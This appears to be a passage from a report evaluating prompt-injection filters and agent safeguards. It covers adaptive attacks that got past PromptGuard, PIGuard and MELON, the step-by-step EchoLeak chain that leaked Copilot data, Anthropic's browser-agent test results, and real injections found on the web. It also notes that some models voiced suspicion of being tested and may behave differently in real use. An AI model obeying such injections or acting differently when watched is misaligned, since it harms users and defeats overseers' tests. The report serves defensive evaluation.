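Meta had reported that 7.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded with PromptGuard 2 in place. In the adaptive test, the search program succeeded in 94% of the scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5 Mini, it did exactly as well as with no filter. PromptGuard also stopped fewer of the fixed attacks than Meta's results suggest. Meta had counted a flag anywhere in a stored record as prevention, which may explain part of the difference.

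Protect AI's detector halved the success rate of the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search program still broke 90% of the scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the 81% success rate with the detector doesn't show that it helped the attacker, because that figure and the one without the detector cover different sets of scenarios. The researchers excluded scenarios in which the detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and deleted it.

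PIGuard resisted the attacks best. It blocked the fixed attack almost completely on all four models, and the search program succeeded in between 49% and 71% of the scenarios. But the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its harmless tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance probably comes from a low threshold for flagging text, which a company would have to raise before employees could use the agent.

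Model Armor, Google's commercial service, is the only proprietary filter of the four. It barely affected the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and failed in 90% of scenarios under the search attack. It did better on GPT-5 Mini, where it reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 56%.

Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. Those rates may well be accurate for the attacks the developers used, but they don't measure how a defence performs once somebody tries to get around it.

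### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text for a tool result and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario while the program got a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

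Success per submission was much lower. In a challenge with PromptGuard 2, it ranged from 1.0% to 23.8%, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the rate was higher with PromptGuard than without it. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so this probably reflects differences in who entered each challenge and what they had already learned.

The published success rate against GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector is 0.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people beat every challenge. A few successes among thousands of submissions would round to 0.0%, but the paper gives no count.

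### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A fixed test measures how a filter handles attacks written by people who didn't know about the filter. The test is even easier if the filter's developers trained it on similar attacks, as PIGuard's developers did with BIPIA. An attacker who can query the filter needs to find only one attack text that it fails to recognise.

Many of the successful injections in the study didn't tell the model to ignore anything. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task, such as creating a record that company policy supposedly required. A filter that has only the text can't check whether the policy exists, and if it flagged every message that mentions a required step, it would block much of a company's ordinary mail.

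Knowing how a defence works also helps attackers. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Against one model, the search program got past MELON in 76% of scenarios without being tailored to it, and in 95% after the researchers gave the program MELON's design.

### How repeated attempts add up

The first section estimated an attacker's chance of success with 200 emails. The contest allows the same calculation for an agent with a filter, since 1.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with PromptGuard 2 at the model's medium reasoning setting. If p is the chance per try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

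| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 300 | 98% |

As with the earlier estimate, the tries aren't independent. Sending the same text twice doesn't help against a classifier that always gives it the same score. Some scenarios may also be close to impossible, so further tries achieve little. The search program usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. But an attacker learns from failures, which makes later tries better than earlier ones.

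*BrowseSafe++* shows that the formula can predict too low or too high. It tested agents without a filter, using injections taken mostly from live websites, and let an attacking program revise them for up to 64 attempts. With GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. The formula predicts about 27% after 64 independent tries, but the program reached 65%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks. The formula predicts 73%, but the program reached only 31%. A first-try success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will resist repeated attacks, since GPT-5.5 had the lower rate on the original injections but the higher rate after the program revised them.

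### AutoDojo: an attacker with little feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a much weaker attacker. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and sees no scores or agent responses. It learns only how many times an injection succeeded, as a thief could by counting the payments that arrive. A language model revises each injection six times, and every version is tried on several user requests, because a real attacker wouldn't know which request will lead the agent to the text.

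The researchers tested filters alongside ROPE and CaMeL, two systems that restrict where a tool call's arguments may come from. DataFilter, the fourth filter, is a language model that removes injected instructions from tool results.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, fixed → adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini, fixed → adaptive attack | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 6.9% → 8.7% | 77.2% |
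| PromptGuard | 54.2% → 49.4% | 3.6% → 5.1% | 84.2% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% → 15.4% | 3.1% → 2.8% | 50.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 0.0% → 5.1% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 0.8% → 4.6% | 71.9% |
| ROPE | 6.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 1.8% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 52.6% |

On GPT-4o-mini, an old model that follows injections readily, the adaptive attacker got past PIGuard in 28% of cases, whereas the fixed attack never worked. Two members of the AutoDojo team had helped develop PIGuard, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

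The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. Against a weak defence, a blunt command often works better than subtle text, and a real attacker would use whichever succeeded. Small differences in the last column mean little because there were only 57 harmless tasks, and PromptGuard didn't make the agent more capable.

Some filters seem hard to justify on GPT-5.4-mini. PIGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 8.7% to 5.1%, but it also lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed by about 30 percentage points. DataFilter gave slightly better protection and lowered that share much less. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded without any defence, so a filter has little room to improve on that.

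Attack success also varied with the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, 17.3% of attacks succeeded when the user had specified exactly what to do, compared with 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the pattern appeared with most filters. If an employee asks an agent to handle whatever suppliers have requested, a stranger's request looks like part of the task. In one of the team's examples, an otherwise ordinary bill listed the attacker's account number as the payee. PIGuard found no command to remove, and the agent sent the payment to the attacker.

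*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but up to 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The researchers ran the adaptive tests on 40 cases they had picked for being vulnerable, so the average over all cases would be lower.

### Do real attackers have these advantages?

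Vendors can fairly object to the 2025 study's numbers, because a stranger emailing a purchasing department doesn't see the filter's score or get 800 tries. AutoDojo weakens this objection considerably, since its attacker had neither advantage and some of its attacks still worked. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent ignored.

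Meta publishes PromptGuard 2, so an attacker may not need to practise on the company's own agent. They can run a copy of the filter in private and revise a text until it gets a low score. They must still guess how the company's agent will respond to the text, which is harder with an unfamiliar model or set of tools.

*MUZZLE* (2026) suggests that an attacker can sometimes get past a filter without accounting for it. Its developers took injections that an automated attacker had found by targeting web agents and ran them through filters including PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector. The filters performed poorly, although nobody had adjusted the injections to evade them.

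Another argument for filters is that they force attackers to make more queries. In the 2025 study, the median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries without a filter, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios that the program never broke, so they understate PIGuard's effect. Even so, 46 queries are few for a program, though writing that many emails by hand would be a nuisance.

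Failed attempts can also raise alerts, which the studies barely cover. In their tests, an attacker could fail dozens of times without anyone blocking the account. Most single alarms are false, but several from one unknown sender are much stronger evidence of an attack, so a company could quarantine all mail from a sender after the third flagged message. The attacker would then need new addresses or a private copy of the filter. This seems to be the best argument for running a filter, but it depends on somebody acting on the alerts.

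Vendors also describe filters as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks, but they found that their own attacks still worked against several detectors combined. LlamaFirewall's two scanners had likewise tended to miss the same attacks.

CaMeL and ROPE protect agents better than injection filters do. Like AgentCap, they check where an account number came from, so they don't have to recognise an attack. In AutoDojo, no adaptive attack succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, and 4.4% succeeded against ROPE. But CaMeL cut task completion on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 26.3%. ROPE cut it by about seven points, although it needs independent tests because members of the AutoDojo team developed it. The 2025 study left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of its scenarios.

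Meta itself doesn't rely on PromptGuard alone. It presents the Rule of Two as a limit on what agents may do until researchers can reliably detect injections.

### Stronger models on both sides

Newer models that resist injections better are also better attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work together on each attack and share notes about what had worked. When three weaker Gemini models were the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model, resisted every attack through 150 queries. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios through 150 queries and in 66% through 320. Three leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, resisted in only 1% of scenarios by the end.

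These tests measured the models with Google's external defences switched off. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure. A model might refuse a harmful action for other reasons, so the results probably overstate how often an attacker could cause damage.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one smaller test with the external defences on. A version of their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. This is far below the 2025 rates, but the attack was also allowed far fewer queries, and the test can't separate the effect of the defences from that of the model.

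### Filters built for adaptive attackers

Developers can also train a filter on attacks adjusted to evade it. *WARD* (2026), a filter for web agents, went through repeated rounds of this training and became harder to evade with each one. It caught nearly all attacks containing text aimed at the filter itself, while existing filters missed many of them. The existing filters also failed more often when the attacker got more tries.

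WARD is the strongest evidence here that filters can improve against attackers who adjust. But its developers used their own attack tools for both training and much of the testing, and an outsider might find an approach those tools never tried. Ma and colleagues similarly note that if defenders retrain a filter on AutoDojo's injections, an attacker can run AutoDojo against it again to look for what it still misses.

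The BrowseSafe++ team also trained a filter, BrowseSafe-Guard. It caught about 98% of injected pages in HTML form and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless ones, a better balance than any of the large models achieved. Those figures are for injections in their original wording, so they don't measure how well the filter catches revised ones.

Filtering the agent's output may be easier. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defensive set-ups against a program that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked the model's replies let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can look for particular secrets, however the attacker words the request. The purchasing department's price agreement would be harder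 to protect this way, as with OpenShell's pattern matching.

Many developers still don't test against adaptive attackers. Shire and Kim designed their 2026 scanner benchmark for an attacker who gets no feedback, and they say so. *RAISED* (2026) presents a method for training models to resist injections and reports an adaptive test in which the attacking program made no progress against most of the defended models. It does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the program may have failed to learn. A company should be equally cautious when a vendor reports that no adaptive attack succeeded, and should ask how many tries the attacker had, what feedback it received, and whether the same attacker could break the agent without the filter.

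## Injection screening in deployed products: Copilot, Claude's browser agent and the open web

Nasr and colleagues attacked filters in research set-ups. Finished products combine a filter with a particular model and other safeguards, so those results may not carry over to them.

Three kinds of evidence help to judge injection screening in deployed products. Researchers can look for injections planted by real attackers, which shows what the attackers are trying to do. Vendors can attack their own products and measure how often they succeed. Vendors can also count how many real injections a product blocks and misses in customer use, which would be the most useful evidence for a buyer. Google has published a study of injections on the open web, and Anthropic has published test results for its browser agent since August 2025, but neither includes such a count.

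### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found that a stranger could make it leak this material by sending a single email. The attack, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, got past several defences in turn, as Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak* (2025):

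1. The email contained an injected instruction. Microsoft had a classifier to detect these, and it missed the message.
2. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model then had the stranger's text and the company's data in the same input.
3. The model followed the instruction and put company data into a link in its answer. A second filter, which was supposed to remove such links, missed it.
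4. The employee's browser opened the link automatically to load an image. The request went through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted destinations, and from there the data could reach the attacker.

The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it. Microsoft published an advisory in June, and customers didn't have to install anything.

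According to RedGem's report, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. However, victims would have had little reason to notice or report an attack that required no action from them.

EchoLeak shows that a deployed classifier can miss an injection in a product that holds sensitive data. It isn't evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers were looking for a message that would get through, and nobody has said how many other injections the classifier caught.

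The data leaked only because the classifier and the link filter both failed and a permitted destination passed the data on. Salesforce's list of image sites had a similar weakness.

Reddy and Gujral recommend better filtering, stricter limits on what Copilot's answers can load, and keeping outsiders' text separate from internal data. Separation would help most, but some tasks require the model to read both, such as comparing a supplier's offer with the current price agreement.

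### Microsoft's other layers

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several defences that Microsoft combines: hardened system prompts, spotlighting, Prompt Shields and a system called FIDES. Microsoft has connected Prompt Shields, its injection scanner, to its security monitoring service, Defender for Cloud, so detections can reach people who may act on them.

These layers differ in how much they depend on judging text. System prompts and spotlighting work only if the model follows them, and spotlighting did badly in the 2025 study. Prompt Shields works only if it recognises the attack. FIDES tracks where information came from and applies rules to it, much as FORGE does, so it could stop a leak even if the scanner missed the email. A buyer can't tell from a list of layers how many injections each one stops, or which ones protect a particular Copilot feature.

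Google also uses several defences for Gemini in its Workspace office programs. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect injection once and then stop working on it.

### Anthropic's browser tests since August 2025

Anthropic has published much more detailed results for its browser agent, which reads web pages, clicks links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. The company released it as a pilot called Claude for Chrome in August 2025. At first, Anthropic relied mainly on permissions. Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before buying or publishing anything or sharing personal data.

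For the pilot of its browser agent, Anthropic tested an autonomous mode against 123 attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called the lower rate catastrophic and doubted that such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic itself didn't recommend the autonomous mode.

In November 2025, Anthropic switched to testing with an attack program that tried and combined techniques known to work. The program made 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's 2026 tests used harder attacks written by professional red-teamers. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

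| Test | Model | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Program, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| 2026 | Opus 5 | The same | 3.70% | 0% |
| 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Red-teamers' attacks, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

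The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 5. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model.

The figures don't form a single trend, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the models and the safeguards between tests. Opus 4.8 had a higher attack success rate without safeguards than the 2025 pilot, probably because the attacks had become much stronger. When Anthropic ran newer models on its original evaluation, no attack succeeded even without safeguards, so it retired that test.

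Anthropic has released newer models than Fable 5.1. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

### How strong the zeros are

Anthropic's current safeguards stopped all 1,100 attempted attacks on Fable 5.1. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.3%. But Anthropic made ten attempts in each environment, and attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. Counted by environment, the result is zero successes in 110, which is compatible with an attacker being able to break up to about 2.7% of similar environments.

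The attackers also had less opportunity to adjust than those in the 2025 study. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then ran them against the newer ones. The attacks still succeeded against the unprotected models, but an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on might find others that work.

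Ten attempts per environment is also a small number. VentureBeat reported on a February 2026 test in which Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. However, the test didn't cover the browser agent, and the model is now old.

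According to Anthropic's help page for the browser agent, its configuration with Opus 4.8 cuts the attack success rate to less than 0.08% in internal tests. In the Opus 5 system card, the 0.08% comes from one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Without safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 environments. The help page doesn't explain how heavily the low rate depends on the safeguards.

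### What screening adds to the model

Three changes could explain the better results. Anthropic trains its models on attacks that have worked before, so the models resist more of them. It also uses probes, which scan the web pages, emails and other tool results that reach the model. If a probe detects a likely injection, the product warns Claude to treat the text with suspicion. The third change is a classifier that checks each action against the user's request before the action runs and blocks any that don't match.

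Only the probes screen for injections. They warn the model but don't remove the text, so a correct detection helps only if the model then behaves more carefully.

Without safeguards, the attack success rate depended heavily on the model. On the same 129 environments, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5, a fall of almost 90%. Newer or more capable models weren't always safer. The rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5, while Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper range, had the lowest rate at 0.93%.

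The browser results don't isolate the effect of the probes. Anthropic compared the unprotected model with "auto mode", which combines the probes and the action classifier. Auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, but the probes could account for most of that reduction or very little of it. The unprotected configuration also doesn't exist in the product, because Claude Cowork, the program Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes. A company deciding whether to turn on auto mode would want to compare the probes alone with the probes plus the classifier, but the system cards don't include that comparison for the browser.

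Tests of Opus 4.5, an older model, provide a rare measure of the probes' effect alone. In the November 2025 test, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, a relative reduction of more than 80%. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a second test of Opus 4.5, using the red-teamers' stronger attacks. The same safeguards, the best available in November 2025, lowered the success rate from 17.6% to 16.7%, a relative reduction of about 5%.

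The two tests differed in that Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning only in the second, Anthropic changed its grading method, and the second test counted only attacks that reached the model. These differences could change the size of the gap, but each test compared the model with and without safeguards under its own conditions. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the November probes detected the techniques they had been built for and missed most of the new ones. PIGuard and other public filters failed in the same way when attackers wrote new text.

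Anthropic has since widened the range of attacks the probes cover. For current versions, the Fable 5.1 system card reports results in two other settings, coding and computer use, with only the probes added. Shade, an attack program made by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. The models used extended reasoning.

| Test and model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios broken, without → with probes |
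|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade: Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade: Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade: Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade: Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Computer use: Fable 5 | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6 → 5 of 14 |
| Computer use: Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |

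In coding, the probes stopped almost four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. This helps substantially if an attacker gets only one or two tries, but with 200 tries the stronger version of Shade still succeeded in nearly every scenario. Its developers trained it on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage few real attackers would have, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test.

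The probes helped much less in computer use. They prevented about a quarter of the successful attempts against Fable 5 and made no difference for Fable 5.1, which had only two successful attacks to prevent. The browser agent reads both page text and screenshots, so neither set of results is a safe substitute for a browser test.

The injection chapters of both system cards also omit how often the safeguards interrupt harmless work. This matters more now that the browser agent can act without asking for approval each time. If the action classifier blocked one ordinary click in twenty, employees might turn off automatic approval and go back to approving actions manually, which most of Anthropic's paid testers did badly. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can also restrict the browser agent to approved domains, a fixed rule that reduces how many pages written by strangers it reads.

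### When another safety filter brings in an older model

Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When the hacking classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This can make the product easier to attack with injections, because Opus 4.8 is less resistant to them.

In the browser test without safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, 20 of them after the session had switched to Opus 4.8. Only about 11% of attempts involved a switch. Roughly one in six of these succeeded, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. The sessions that switched may have contained harder attacks, so the older model may not explain the entire difference.

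The effect was even clearer in the coding tests. With the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came from those answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On a separate benchmark of attacks collected in public contests, switching models made almost no difference.

Blocked hacking requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that such blocks fell by about 60% in early testing. Fewer sessions should therefore switch to the older model. A company testing an agent needs to include these switches, because the model named on the product may not be the one that processes the injected text.

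### Injections that Google found on the open web

A vendor's red-teamers choose their own attacks, which may not resemble the ones people plant on real websites. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, mostly static ones, including blogs and forums. The archive lacks most social media because it leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers.

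Google first searched for common phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to an AI. It then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps were needed because most of the initial matches were harmless articles, research papers and teaching material about prompt injection. Shire and Kim's pattern scanner had also performed poorly on this kind of text.

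Most of the injections that Google found weren't attempts to steal anything:

- Pranks told AI assistants to change their tone.
- Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context when summarising a page.
- Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, sometimes with text that seemed to come from automated marketing software.
- Other owners tried to keep AI agents away. One page sent them to a second page that never finished loading.
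- A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to make an agent delete the user's files.

The malicious injections were mostly crude. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and many of the injections appeared to be experiments. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who misleads them.

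Unit 42, a security company's research group, also found injections on live websites (*Fooling AI Agents*). Khodayari (2026) concludes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that text meant to interfere with AI systems is already part of the web and a growing source of tension between sites and the automated systems that read them.

Google repeated its search on several monthly archives and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The size of the archive also varies from month to month, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. The rise is a reason to keep monitoring malicious injections, but 32% isn't a reliable estimate of how fast the threat is growing.

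The study measures how common certain injections are, not how well a filter detects them. To measure detection, researchers need a collection in which they know about every attack, including those the filter misses. Google found its examples by searching for familiar phrases, so it would have missed injections written in ordinary business language. A filter tested on these examples would also seem better at detecting injections than it is, because they all contain phrases that even a simple scanner can find.

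The number of planted injections also doesn't show how many agents read or obeyed them. An injection on a page that nobody visits is harmless, while one on a popular site could reach thousands of agents. Common Crawl also doesn't cover private email, which both the stranger writing to the purchasing department and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot used.

### Counting real attacks that a product blocks

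Vendors are well placed to fill this gap. Anthropic says its collection of attacks includes some found by monitoring real use, and Google says it can identify and neutralise threats as they appear. But Anthropic's browser announcement, the injection chapters of its system cards and Google's study don't give the number of real attacks the safeguards stopped.

A vendor that reports how many attacks its scanner blocked also needs to publish the number of documents examined and have people check a sample of the alarms. If it reports 50,000 blocked injections in a month, most of those could be false alarms because attacks are so rare.

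Missed attacks are harder to count because the scanner hasn't flagged them. Reviewers could read a random sample of the documents it let through, but if one in 100,000 contains an injection, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The vendor might then wrongly conclude that the scanner misses nothing.

A second layer of screening can reveal some of the attacks that the first layer misses. If Anthropic's action classifier blocks a harmful action after the probes have passed the page that caused it, the vendor knows the probes missed an attack. Counting such cases would give a minimum number of misses, since an attack that gets past both layers may leave no trace. The vendor could also plant test injections in live traffic, although the result would again depend on which attacks it chose.

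Figures from real use are becoming more important because models may behave differently in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

Until vendors publish such figures, a company can gather some of its own. The purchasing department could run a scanner in logging mode on a month of its mail, have someone check every alarm, and add a few dozen test attacks written by people who haven't seen the scanner's training examples. This would give a useful estimate of false alarms and a rougher one of how many attacks the scanner misses.
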